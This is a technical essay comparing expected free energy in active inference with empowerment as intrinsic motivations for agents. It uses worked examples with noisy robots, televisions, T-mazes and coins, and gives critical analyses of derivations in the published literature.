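Stronger preferences make the robot avoid noise instead of seeking it. In the table, the robot with 99/1 preferences scores 0.21 bits with 10% misfires and 0.01 with none. If the preference for the unwanted state is one in a million, the value Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave to running out of energy, 10% misfires raise the risk from almost zero to 1.52 bits. This happens because the penalty for an unwanted state has no upper limit, and entropy can offset at most 1 bit of it in a world with two states.

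This explains why researchers can describe the same objective as risk-averse. Da Costa and colleagues show that an agent minimizing expected free energy avoids choices that could bring a large loss, even when the expected payoff is neutral. They add that a reward-maximizing agent would behave the same way if a designer tuned its reward function appropriately.

In *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that minimizes expected free energy on a grid with a dangerous shortcut. Some cells on the shortest path to the goal had random transitions that could drop the agent into a sink state, while a longer path avoided those cells. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and falling into a sink gave a reward of −1. The sensors were noisy too, but the agents knew all the probabilities in advance. The expected free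 energy agent avoided the shortcut and consistently did better than an agent using a form of KL control.

Both agents had the same preferences, so a dislike of the sink can't by itself explain why they behaved differently. The more successful agent also had two factors that the other lacked, which Nuijten and colleagues call epistemic priors. One makes an action more probable the more random its resulting state is, and the other makes a state more probable the less noisy its observations are. The first alone would draw the agent toward the dangerous cells, even though its behavior looks at first like an aversion to actuator noise.

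Nuijten and colleagues say the agent took the detour because it recognized the "epistemic risk" of those cells. But the agents knew the transition probabilities, so the danger came from chance rather than ignorance. KL control did worse because, in the form used here, it infers a plan by treating its preferences as evidence about the future, which makes lucky transitions look more likely than they are. It is less clear why the other agent did better. Observation noise along the shortcut might have led it to avoid that route, or the method might have corrected the optimism in some other way, since it recalculates both priors from the agent's beliefs on every pass. Repeating the test with perfect sensors would remove the second prior's influence and show the first one's effect.

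### The television as a changing state

The television discussed earlier showed one of four pictures at random, and the agent's model treated the picture as a noisy observation of an unchanging state. With flat preferences over pictures, the agent was indifferent between the television and a wall that always showed picture A. Suppose the designer instead makes the picture part of the hidden state. The television then changes this state at random at every step, and the agent observes it without noise.

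The television's ambiguity falls from 2 bits to zero, because the picture is no longer uncertain once the state is known. Its risk is still zero, because the predicted pictures still match the flat preferences. The wall still scores 2 bits, so the agent prefers the television by 2 bits, and under the softmax rule it now watches it 80% of the time instead of half.

The other reading of expected free energy gives the same answer. Each picture is as unpredictable as the last, and seeing it removes all of the agent's uncertainty about it, so watching provides 2 bits of state information gain at every step.

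The two models assign the same probability to every sequence of pictures, so we could not tell which is right by watching. They differ only in what the designer chose to call a state. Empowerment over observations is the same under both, because it depends only on p(o|a), the probability of each picture given the action. With "look at the television" and "look at the wall" as its two actions, the agent has 0.56 bits of empowerment under either model.

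In the outcome-based version, the change of model always lowers the television's score by exactly 2 bits, but this isn't always enough to change the agent's choice. An agent that places 97% of its preference on picture A now scores the television at 2.99 bits instead of 4.99, but it still looks at the wall because the wall scores only 0.04 bits.

In the state-based version, the result also depends on whether the picture still exists when the agent looks away. Suppose the agent has flat preferences over all states. If the television keeps changing while the agent faces the wall, there are eight states, four for each direction, and the agent is indifferent because both choices score 1 bit. If the picture exists only while the agent watches, there are five states, and the agent prefers the television because its score is lower, 0.32 bits against 2.32 for the wall. When the picture was observation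 noise, flat preferences over states favored the wall by 2 bits.

A published simulation shows the same contrast as these calculated television scores. Parr and Friston (2017), in *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference*, gave an agent four stimuli to look at, each with one of three possible identities. The agent had no preferences among outcomes, so only information gain guided its gaze. It looked less often at a location where its sensor was less precise, and more often at a stimulus that changed identity more readily than the others.

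Parr and Friston explain the second result by how uncertainty returns after the agent looks. In the grid of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, the food source has a 20% chance of changing at each step, so looking again is worth 0.72 bits after one step, 0.90 after two and 0.97 after three. Looking again at a stimulus that never changes is worth nothing once the agent has identified it. The television is the opposite extreme, since looking at it is worth the full 2 bits again after a single step.

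Checking on things that change is often sensible. A traffic light is a volatile state, and a driver who glances at it repeatedly uses the information to decide what to do next. The picture on the television affects nothing, but watching it still yields state information gain, because that term measures only how much the agent learns.

*Scaling active inference* (2019) argues that information gain helps with the "TV-problem" because it measures how much a signal changes the agent's beliefs, not how much information the signal contains. The argument holds for beliefs about the model's parameters and for static that the model treats as sensor noise, but it fails when the static is a state the agent has beliefs about.

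With a sensor that adds no noise, information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observation. *Active inference and deep generative modeling for cognitive ultrasound* (2024) relies on the slightly more general result that, if the noise is the same for every action, the most informative action is the one whose observation has the highest predicted entropy. This works well for a scanner, where the uncertainty is mainly about a patient's anatomy, but an agent choosing between television channels by the same rule would select the most random one.

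Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove that the attraction can reduce an agent's reward. They measure regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the world and acts optimally. Part of the state information term doesn't shrink as data accumulate. In some environments, an agent guided by this term has regret that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so it keeps making the same mistake however much experience it has.

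### Dividing one quantity between the two objectives

A short identity shows how empowerment and state information gain are related. Let Π be the agent's policy, chosen at random from some fixed distribution, let S be the state that results, and let O be the observation. The policy affects the observation only through the state. Once the state is known, the policy therefore provides no further information about the observation, and

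I(Π,S;O) = I(S;O)

The chain rule of information theory splits the left-hand side into what the policy reveals about the observation and what the state reveals beyond that:

I(Π,S;O) = I(Π;O) + I(S;O|Π)

Together, these give

I(S;O) = I(Π;O) + I(S;O|Π)

Empowerment maximizes the first term on the right over distributions of policies. The second term is the average, over policies, of the state information gain that expected free energy rewards.

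For the corridor robot with "go left" and "go right" equally likely, the identity gives these values:

| Misfire rate | Camera error rate | Total, I(S;O) | Control, I(Π;O) | State information gain, I(S;O given Π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

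The camera determines the sum of control and state information gain, and the wheel determines how that sum is divided between them. Each bit of control lost to misfires becomes a bit of state information gain. With a perfect wheel, the robot knows in advance where it will be, so it learns nothing new about its state by looking. If the wheel is completely unreliable, the robot can't predict its position from the command and has to look to find out where it is.

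This exact exchange depends on the symmetry of the corridor, where the robot is equally likely to end up in either cell at every misfire rate. In general, actuator noise can also change the total by changing how often each state occurs. The identity itself follows from the chain rule and holds for any distribution over policies.

In a T-maze described by Wilson and colleagues, the cue to the cheese's location provides 1 bit of state information gain and also raises the agent's empowerment. Wilson and colleagues argue that designers need not add empowerment as a separate objective, because minimizing free energy already produces accurate beliefs and actions that preserve the agent's ability to form them. Their argument holds in the maze because the cheese stays where it is, so the agent can act on what it has learned. The television provides twice as much information at every step, but the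 picture has changed by the time the agent could use it, so the agent's empowerment doesn't rise. Exploration therefore increases empowerment only if the agent learns something that remains useful.

The distribution over policies also matters. If the robot always orders "right", its policy carries no information, so I(Π;O) is zero. With a perfect camera and 10% misfires, the remaining 0.47 bits are all state information gain. Its empowerment is still 0.53 bits, because empowerment measures what the robot could do.

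*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) also distinguishes the two objectives, associating empowerment with control over the environment and expected free energy with information gain. Others have argued that one objective contains the other.

### Is empowerment active inference without risk?

In an appendix to *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston and colleagues state that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which all policies are equally risky. They start from a free energy for the whole distribution over policies, which is the average expected free energy minus the entropy of the policies. They then multiply the ambiguity by a weight, β, which they set to

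β = H(Π|S) / H(O|S)

The numerator is the uncertainty about which policy the agent followed, for someone who knows only the final state. With this weight, the ambiguity term becomes H(Π|S), and the free energy becomes

F = average risk + H(Π|S) − H(Π) = average risk − I(Π;S)

If every policy has the same risk, minimizing F means maximizing I(Π;S), the information that the policy provides about the state. Friston and colleagues interpret this as keeping options open and avoiding situations with only one escape route.

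The algebra is correct, and the conclusion follows when the agent is in one place, its policies are equally risky, and it only has to decide how often to use each. Choosing these frequencies to minimize F, with β adjusting as they change, then maximizes I(Π;S). This is the same maximization that defines empowerment, except that it uses states instead of observations. With 10% misfires and 10% camera errors, β is 1, so the weighted formula equals ordinary expected free energy.

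But an empowerment-maximizing agent also compares places, and noise usually makes the risk differ between them. The average risk itself contains the information that F subtracts:

average risk = I(Π;S) + D[ q(s) ‖ p*(s) ]

Here q(s) is the distribution of states averaged over policies. Substituting this into F cancels I(Π;S) and leaves only the divergence between q(s) and the preferences.

The next table compares three wheels for a robot with flat preferences over the two cells and a camera that errs 10% of the time. "Go left" and "go right" are again equally likely.

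| Misfire rate | β | Average risk (bits) | I(Π;S) (bits) | F (bits) | Ordinary expected free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.47 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

Within each row, both commands are equally risky, as the claim requires. Yet F is zero for all three wheels, so it doesn't favor the one that gives the robot the most control. Ordinary expected free energy, in which β is always 1, favors the wheel that gives the robot no control. In a figure caption that points to the reason, Friston and colleagues assume a steady state, in which the average distribution of states matches the preferred one, and note that risk then becomes the information between policies and states.

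A designer also can't choose a single fixed value for the weight β, because it depends on how noisy the wheel and camera are and on how often the agent uses each policy. If the camera is perfect but the wheel misfires, calculating β would require dividing by zero. Actuator noise is easiest to study in this fully observed case.

The information in F is also measured between policies and states, so camera errors don't affect it. When the wheel and the camera each have 10% errors, it is 0.53 bits, while empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it is 0.32 bits. The claim is therefore about what Takahashi and Hayashi call state empowerment.

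### Kiefer's derivation

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, tries to connect expected free energy to empowerment as originally defined, in terms of observations. He first gives an informal argument. Without preferences, expected free energy reduces to the negative state information gain, so the agent seeks information between states and observations. By choosing actions, it also chooses how the states change. Kiefer concludes that the agent in effect chooses states to maximize the information between its actions and its observations.

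The identity above shows where this argument fails. The state information gain is I(S;O) minus the information the policy provides. With a perfect camera and a wheel that misfires half the time, this gain is at its maximum of 1 bit, while the actions provide no information about the observations.

Kiefer then rearranges the formula for empowerment, with its sign reversed so that it resembles a free energy:

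−I(π;o) = H(o|π) − H(π)

= E[ H(o|s) ] + H(s|π) − H(π)

= ambiguity − I(π;s)

He reads the last line as two drives, one to avoid ambiguity and one to gain control. If it were correct, maximizing empowerment would mean minimizing the same ambiguity that appears in expected free energy.

The first line uses the entropy of the policies, but the definition of mutual information requires the entropy of the observations. Kiefer also calls I(π;s) "state information gain", although it measures the information that the policy, not the observation, gives about the state. Neither point affects the numbers for the corridor robot, because the policies, states and observations all have an entropy of 1 bit when the commands are equally likely.

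The second line does affect them. The state and the observation together have an entropy of H(s|π) + E[H(o|s)] once the policy is known. To get the entropy of the observation alone, we have to subtract the uncertainty about the state that remains after the observation:

H(o|π) = E[ H(o|s) ] + H(s|π) − H(s|o,π)

Kiefer leaves out the last term. With 10% misfires and 10% camera errors, I(π;s) is 0.53 bits and the ambiguity is 0.47 bits, so his formula gives an empowerment of about 0.06 bits. Direct calculation gives 0.32 bits. The 0.26-bit difference is the uncertainty he omits, which exists because an unexpected report could mean that either the wheel or the camera failed.

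The omission doesn't affect the result if either the camera or the wheel is perfect, because the policy and the observation then determine the state. When both are unreliable, the error can be large. With 20% misfires and 20% camera errors, Kiefer's formula gives −0.44 bits when the true value is 0.10, even though mutual information can't be negative.

Correcting the formula gives

I(π;o) = I(π;s) − I(π;s|o)

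The last term is the information about the state that the policy would still provide to someone who had already seen the observation. Camera noise reduces empowerment by this amount, which isn't generally equal to the ambiguity. In the example with 10% errors, the reduction is 0.21 bits and the ambiguity is 0.47 bits.

Even where Kiefer's formula is exact, the connection to expected free energy has the wrong sign. His last line subtracts I(π;s) from the ambiguity, whereas the average expected free energy adds it, because the average risk contains it. Kiefer also appeals to the free energy that Friston and colleagues use, which includes a reward for varied policies. With β equal to 1, that free energy is

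ambiguity + D[ q(s) ‖ p*(s) ] − H(Π|S)

so it rewards uncertainty about which policy led to the current state. Friston and colleagues make a similar observation about people and mice: knowing where one of them is doesn't reveal how it got there. For an empowerment-maximizing agent, such uncertainty is a loss of control.

Neither paper tests the proposed equivalence in a simulation. The published version of Kiefer's paper keeps the same derivation but adds a caution. Kiefer expects active inference agents, which also have preferences, to act quite differently from agents that only maximize empowerment, because an agent that commits to a goal stops keeping its options open.

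## Correcting for noise by feedback

The empowerment values so far come from open-loop plans, in which the agent chooses a whole sequence of actions in advance and only its final observation counts. In a closed-loop plan, each action can depend on what the agent has observed up to that point. An agent that sees a misfire can often correct it, but open-loop empowerment does not measure this ability.

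Salge and colleagues used open-loop sequences because they could treat each sequence as a single large action. They expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation. Later work, some of it by Salge and Polani, found that feedback makes a large difference when actions are unreliable.

### A line of cells

Suppose a robot stands on a line of cells and has two commands. "Stay" always keeps it in place. "Step" moves it one cell to the right 70% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it is. The robot can observe its position and has two time steps. Its goal is to end exactly one cell to the right of where it started.

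| Plan | No cells | One cell | Two cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay twice | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Step once, stay once | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Step twice | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| Step until there, then stay | 9% | 91% | 0% |

The first three rows cover every fixed plan, and the best succeeds 70% of the time. The closed-loop plan in the last row fails only if both steps fail. It would succeed 97% of the time with three steps and 99% with four. A longer fixed plan still couldn't do better than 70%, because a second "step" is more likely to overshoot than to repair a failure.

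Fixed plans give the robot 0.79 bits of empowerment over its final cell, equivalent to 1.73 perfectly distinct outcomes. Closed-loop plans raise this to 0.94 bits, or 1.92 outcomes. With a perfectly reliable step, empowerment would be 1.58 bits, or three outcomes, so feedback recovers only about a fifth of the empowerment lost to noise.

Feedback helps more when plans are longer. Without feedback, the corridor robot whose "stay" and "cross" commands each misfire 10% of the time had 0.08 bits of empowerment over five steps. If it can see where it is, only a misfire on the last step matters, and its empowerment is 0.53 bits however long the plan is. With feedback, the number of cells the robot can reliably choose between on a long line grows in proportion to the number of steps, rather than to its square root.

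An agent that maximizes open-loop empowerment uses the fixed sequences only to score places. It can still correct a misfire when it moves, but it may avoid places where it would have had plenty of control.

### Options instead of action sequences

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) replaces action sequences with options. An option is a policy that selects each action based on the current state and also determines when to stop. For example, an option could be to step until reaching a particular state, then stay there. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the option, Ω, and the state where it ends.

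To learn a set of options, the agent picks one at random and follows it. An inference function, q, then guesses from the final state which option the agent was following. The agent's reward is

log q(Ω | start, end) − log p(Ω | start)

where p is the probability of picking that option. With 30 equally likely options, a confident correct guess earns log 30. Options that end in the same place are hard to tell apart and earn less, so the agent learns options that lead to different places. The average reward never exceeds the true mutual information, because the guesses may be imperfect.

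Gregor and colleagues built a "dangerous" grid world to show how badly open-loop estimates can mislead an agent. A narrow corridor opens onto a square whose cells alternate in color like a chessboard. On one color only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a corner where it is stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent following a fixed sequence of actions soon loses track of which color it is on.

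They calculated open-loop empowerment exactly for sequences of one to six steps. It was low in the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent maximizing it would stay in the corridor. An agent that observes its position can cross the square safely, and their agent learned options that did so. They say closed-loop empowerment in the square grows quadratically with the length of the option. They must mean the number of reachable cells, since empowerment is a logarithm.

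They also compared learned open-loop and closed-loop agents in grids where a random push followed each move. In a 10-by-10 grid, doubling the length of the options from 10 to 20 steps raised the effective number of reachable states from 3.7 to 4.1 for the open-loop agent and from 12.6 to 15.1 for the closed-loop agent. In a 25-by-25 grid of four rooms, with 25-step options, the number was 4.7 for the open-loop agent and 45.9 for the closed-loop agent. Feedback therefore raised the number about tenfold in the four rooms, but this was still only about a ninth of the roughly 403 states that the closed-loop agent had reached there without noise.

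These comparisons are less exact than the calculation for the dangerous grid because they depend on how well the agents learned. The comparisons used a second version of the algorithm, in which the actions themselves are the options. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) showed that random transitions bias this version's reward, which keeps the agent from reaching maximal empowerment.

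In two other tests, closed-loop agents distinguished what they could control from what changed at random. Adding two randomly moving objects to the four rooms did not change the agent's empowerment. In another world, the agent could change the values of two handwritten digits, but the image of each digit was random. It reached an empowerment equivalent to 99.5 states, almost exactly the 100 pairs of digits it could control, although there were billions of possible pairs of images.

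### Separating influence from prediction

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, defined another closed-loop measure. Process empowerment is the most information that the actions and the intermediate observations together can provide about the final observation:

max I(Oₙ; A₁…Aₙ, O₁…Oₙ₋₁)

The maximum is over all closed-loop policies, which are too numerous to list. Five actions and five steps give 3,125 fixed action sequences, but if each action could lead to two observations, there would be 5³¹ closed-loop plans, or about 5 × 10²¹. Tiomkin and colleagues extended the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to adjust the action probabilities separately for each history, although the number of histories still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

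The main test was a "windy bridge", three cells long, with water on both sides and a large open area at the far end. Wind sometimes pushed the agent to a random neighboring cell, and falling into the water reduced its empowerment to zero. Open-loop empowerment dipped in the middle of the bridge, so an agent climbing toward higher values would never have crossed. Process empowerment rose steadily from one end to the other. Averaged over the whole world, the two measures were equal without wind. Both fell as the wind increased, but open-loop empowerment fell faster.

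In a second test, a built-in rule pushed the agent to the right along a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Combining this rule with open-loop empowerment guided the agent around the obstacle when there was no noise, but failed when 20% of moves were random. Process empowerment still worked at that noise level.

However, process empowerment can be high even when the agent controls nothing. Suppose a television picks one of four pictures at random and keeps showing it, and the robot can't affect the choice. The last picture the robot sees can be predicted from the first, so process empowerment is 2 bits. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes this kind of randomness, and say they chose it because they could compute it. We therefore can't attribute the whole gap between the two curves in the windy world to the agent's corrections.

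They suggest a purer measure that leaves the intermediate observations out of the information but still lets the agent react to them. If this measure is the ordinary mutual information between the actions and the final observation, it would have the same problem, because the robot could issue a command that matches the picture it has just seen. The command would then predict the final picture without having caused it.

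Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, avoids this by asking what the actions add to each observation beyond what earlier observations already revealed:

I(A→O) = Σₜ I(A₁…Aₜ; Oₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁)

For the robot that copies the television, every term is zero. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, used directed information to define closed-loop empowerment. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, building on a theorem that splits the mutual information between actions and observations into a part that flows from actions to observations and a part that flows from observations to actions, which for the copying robot contains all 2 bits.

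The different definitions give different answers for the robot on the line:

| Measure | Reliable step (bits) | 70% step (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plans to final cell | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Closed-loop plans to final cell | 1.58 | 0.94 |
| Directed information to whole path | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| Process empowerment | 1.58 | 1.27 |

With the unreliable step, process empowerment exceeds the directed information, the most the robot's actions can convey through its whole path. The excess comes from luck, because whether the first step worked helps predict the final cell.

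The directed information on this line is the same with or without feedback. Each step's result depends only on that step's command, and Capdepuy notes that feedback can't raise the capacity of a channel without memory. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses the whole-path measure because it is never lower than the open-loop one, but here it doesn't show the benefit of correcting errors. Feedback improves the robot's control over where it ends up without increasing the amount of information its path can carry. In the dangerous grid, where one mistake affects every later move, feedback could increase both.

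### Imagining later observations

Active inference has the same distinction. Friston and colleagues describe the usual policies as open-loop, because the agent gives each fixed sequence of actions one expected free energy. Their alternative, sophisticated inference, scores one action at a time and includes what the agent would do after each possible observation. For a belief b and an action a,

G(b,a) = risk + ambiguity + Σ p(o′|b,a) Σ q(a′|b′) G(b′,a′)

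The first two terms apply to the next step. The sums run over the observations o′ that might follow and the actions a′ the agent might then take. For each imagined observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′, and the softmax rule then gives the action probabilities q(a′|b′). The agent repeats the calculation until it reaches its planning horizon. Friston and colleagues point out that this resembles the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for optimal decisions, but their recursion runs over beliefs instead of states.

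Suppose the robot on the line assigns 98% of its preference for where it ends up to its target cell and 1% to each neighboring cell. Among fixed plans, "step, then stay" and "stay, then step" both score 1.13 bits, so the robot is indifferent between stepping now and stepping later. Under the recursion, waiting still scores 1.13 bits, but stepping first scores 0.36 bits if the robot then takes the better second action. The score is lower because the robot can step again only if the first step fails, which it cannot do under a fixed plan.

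Replanning after each real observation doesn't fully make up for the difference. If the robot chose between the two tied plans by coin flip and then replanned, it would succeed 91% of the time after stepping first and 70% after waiting, or 80.5% on average. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) also distinguishes feedback within an imagined future from replanning after real observations. In its Reactivity Maze, the advantage of sophisticated inference came from combining a drive for information with plans in which later actions depend on later states, and did not depend on searching a tree of possible futures.

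The recursion also changes the value of information. Friston and colleagues give a rat two moves in a T-maze like the one with the cheese and the shock, but with a cue that is right only 95% of the time. A rat that plans in advance to visit the cue and then turn right finds the reward half the time, while one that follows the cue finds it 95% of the time. An ordinary active inference agent values the cue only for its information, while a sophisticated agent also values the better choice that the information makes possible.

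To keep the search manageable, Friston and colleagues suggest dropping imagined observations and actions less likely than a threshold such as 1/16. The robot's 30% failure rate is well above this, but an agent using that threshold would not plan for a slip that happens one time in twenty. This could be serious if the slip were dangerous.

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) proved in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that the standard scheme can produce reward-maximizing actions when it plans one step ahead, but not further. Sophisticated inference can do so for any finite horizon. The choice of scheme therefore also affects comparisons between expected free energy and empowerment. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote calculate expected free energy recursively, but they calculate empowerment from fixed action sequences that ignore intermediate observations. This puts empowerment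 at a disadvantage wherever the agent could correct for chance events, and its shorter planning horizon is a further disadvantage.

### Agents that don't know what they did

An agent needs to know where it is to correct an error, and knowing which command it gave helps it work out its position. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares agents that know their past actions with agents that have to infer them. Some versions of active inference assume that animals, including humans, neither have nor need an internal copy of their motor commands, which neuroscientists call an efference copy. An agent without one has to infer from its observations which policy it has probably been following, and then decide whether to continue.

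In two navigation tasks, the action-unaware agents performed about as well as the action-aware ones, despite what the paper calls a severe disadvantage. How much not knowing its past actions affects an agent's performance should depend on the noise. If the robot on the line can see its cell and knows how its commands work, it can choose its next command just as well without remembering the last one.

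When the camera is foggy, it matters whether the robot knows which command it gave. Suppose the corridor robot with the slipping wheel has ordered a crossing. If it knows this, it is 97% sure of being in the right-hand cell after the report "right" and 31% sure after "left". If it considers "stay" and "cross" equally likely to have been its command, these figures fall to 86% and 7%. After the report "left", it is then too confident that it hasn't moved, because it can't take into account that it ordered a crossing.

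Learning is also harder for an action-unaware agent. A robot that knows it ordered a step and sees that it hasn't moved has evidence that its wheel slips, but one that doesn't know what it ordered may conclude that it ordered "stay". If the robot on the line gives its two commands equally often, watching whether it moved provides 1 bit about each command when the wheel is reliable, but only 0.49 bits when steps succeed 70% of the time. This is the mutual information that empowerment maximizes, so actuator noise that reduces an agent's control also makes it harder for an action-unaware agent to tell what it did.

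## Telling irreducible noise from ignorance

An agent calculates both objectives with the probabilities in its own model, so anything it hasn't learned yet looks random to it. Expected free energy can include a separate term, novelty, for what the agent could still learn about its model. Empowerment has no such term, so a motor that a robot has never used can score as low as a broken one.

### Novelty and a coin of unknown bias

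The agent subtracts novelty, the expected information gain about its model's parameters θ once the state is known, from the other two terms:

G(π) = risk + ambiguity − I(θ;o|s,π)

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, call this term parameter information gain. Their agent starts with a count of one for each possible outcome and adds one to an outcome's count each time it occurs. For a coin, it estimates the probability of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2).

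Suppose a machine in the right cell tosses a coin, and the robot considers every bias equally likely, from always tails to always heads. The table shows what happens if half the tosses come up heads.

| Tosses seen | Ambiguity (bits) | Novelty (bits) | Ambiguity − novelty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

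The robot calculates ambiguity from its current estimate of the odds, which is 50/50 in every row. Its total uncertainty about the next toss therefore stays the same, but less of it comes from ignorance in each successive row. The last column shows the noise the robot expects would remain if it knew the bias exactly.

Ambiguity can also fall if what looked like noise turns out to follow a rule. If the first ten tosses all come up heads, ambiguity drops to 0.41 bits and novelty to 0.05 bits.

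In an unfamiliar, noisy place, ambiguity counts against a visit and novelty counts in favor. Novelty never exceeds ambiguity, because a toss can't reveal more about the coin than the robot's uncertainty about the toss. Suppose the only alternative to the machine is a sign that always reads "heads". With flat preferences over the two places, the machine scores 1.72 bits at first and the sign scores 1 bit. Under the softmax rule, the robot visits the machine 38% of the time, falling to 33% as the novelty fades. With flat preferences over heads and tails, a lower risk offsets the machine's ambiguity, as it did for the television. The machine then scores 0.72 bits at first and the sign still scores 1 bit, so the robot visits the machine 55% of the time, falling to 50%.

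A robot that had flat preferences over places and always chose the lowest score would never toss the coin. It would never find out even if the coin had two heads and so was as predictable as the sign.

### How ignorance lowers empowerment

Suppose the corridor robot gets new motors that carry out "go left" and "go right" perfectly, but the robot has to learn this by counting outcomes. After n trials of each command, it assigns probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the correct result.

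| Trials of each command | Estimated reliability | Empowerment in the robot's model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 8 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.92 |

The robot's objective empowerment is 1 bit throughout. But after eight trials of each command without a misfire, its subjective empowerment is the same as it would be if the robot knew that its motors misfired 10% of the time.

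This can make a short-sighted agent avoid things it could learn to control. Suppose a panel has one button that turns a lamp on and another that turns it off, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Its subjective empowerment over the lamp is zero. A single press would reveal the wiring and raise it to 1 bit. If a familiar panel nearby offers 0.53 bits, a robot that looks one step ahead will choose the familiar one every time, even though the new panel would give a higher total over three steps (2 bits against 1.59).

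Salge and colleagues, discussing their collision experiment, speculate that this difference depends on the horizon. In the short term, an agent protects its empowerment by avoiding an unpredictable neighbor, but in the long term it might gain more by interacting with the neighbor and learning how it moves. They add that this works only if the agent can learn to predict the noise. If the lamp flickered at random, the robot's empowerment would also start at zero, but pressing buttons would never raise it.

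"Horizon" here must mean how far ahead the agent plans for its own learning, not just how long its action sequences are. Before the robot knows the wiring, a fixed sequence of any length leaves the lamp equally likely to end up on or off, so the robot's empowerment over the final reading stays at zero.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that a state, too, can look noisy only because the agent has too little data about it, in which case exploring it would serve long-term empowerment. To calculate empowerment in one state, an agent needs to know only what its actions would do from there, not how the whole world works. But they describe the theory of empowerment with incomplete models as only beginning, and they gave their own agent an exact model.

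### Optimism about unknown outcomes

Jung and colleagues had already built an agent that combines empowerment with learning. It starts with no model of a pendulum and learns one with Gaussian processes, which predict the next state for each action and attach a variance to the prediction. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It predicts the state that each of its five actions would lead to.
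2. It calculates three-step empowerment in each of those states, using the learned model and all 125 action sequences.
3. It raises each score toward the highest possible value, log 125, in proportion to how uncertain the prediction in step 1 was.
4. It takes the action with the highest score and records the result.

The third step reverses the usual effect of ignorance. If the agent has no idea where an action leads, it scores that action as though each of the 125 sequences that could follow it would have a different outcome.

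The agent reached the upright position after about 250 steps, and its behavior settled within three episodes of 500 steps each. Jung and colleagues compared it with RMAX, a reinforcement learning algorithm that is also optimistic about unvisited states. They gave RMAX an explicit penalty for not being upright. RMAX took 23 to 165 episodes to settle, depending on how finely they divided the states into cells. Measured by that penalty, RMAX's final performance was somewhat better than the empowerment agent's.

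Much of the speed difference probably comes from the models. RMAX had to visit each cell separately, whereas a Gaussian process generalizes from a few samples. The bonus in step 3, not empowerment itself, drove the exploration.

The pendulum's motion is deterministic, so this experiment didn't test whether the agent would mistake noise for ignorance. In principle, the bonus should handle some noise. When a Gaussian process's settings are fixed, its variance at a point depends on how much data it has nearby, not on the values observed. The bonus would therefore fade as the agent gathers data, even from a television showing random static.

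### Ignorance of the current state

An agent can have a perfect model and still not know which state it is in. Salge and colleagues call empowerment context-free if the agent has no information about its state. To calculate it, the agent averages the effects of each action over all the states it might be in, and then finds the channel capacity. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) explains that for context-dependent empowerment, the agent instead finds the capacity for each state separately and then averages the capacities.

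For example, Salge and colleagues describe an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid and whose sensor reports its coordinates. If the agent knows where it is, each move leads to a different, predictable reading, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it is, it can't predict the reading after any move, and its context-free empowerment is zero. If the sensor instead reported the change in its coordinates after each move, the agent would have 2 bits without knowing its position.

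The agent can reach its highest empowerment by distinguishing only between states in which its actions have different effects. A robot that knows which way its steering works gains no empowerment from knowing what is on television. State information gain also counts distinctions between states in which actions have the same effects, so a changing picture can keep an expected free energy agent watching.

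In the T-maze of Wilson and colleagues, reading a cue raises empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. The result fits this pattern, because the cue shows the agent what "go left" and "go right" will lead to. If the cue were right only 95% of the time, empowerment would rise to 1.40 bits, and at 75%, to 1.10 bits.

Suppose the maze shuffled the cheese and the shock each time the agent entered an arm. The agent's empowerment at the start would still be 1 bit, but the cue would no longer raise it. Initial empowerment therefore doesn't distinguish random arms from merely unknown ones.

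The result also depends on which observations are included. In the standard version of this maze in pymdp, a software package for active inference, the agent also senses its own position. Each action then leads to its own set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start, even though the agent knows nothing about the cheese. Wilson and colleagues suggest including only the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about.

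### Slips and hostile intentions

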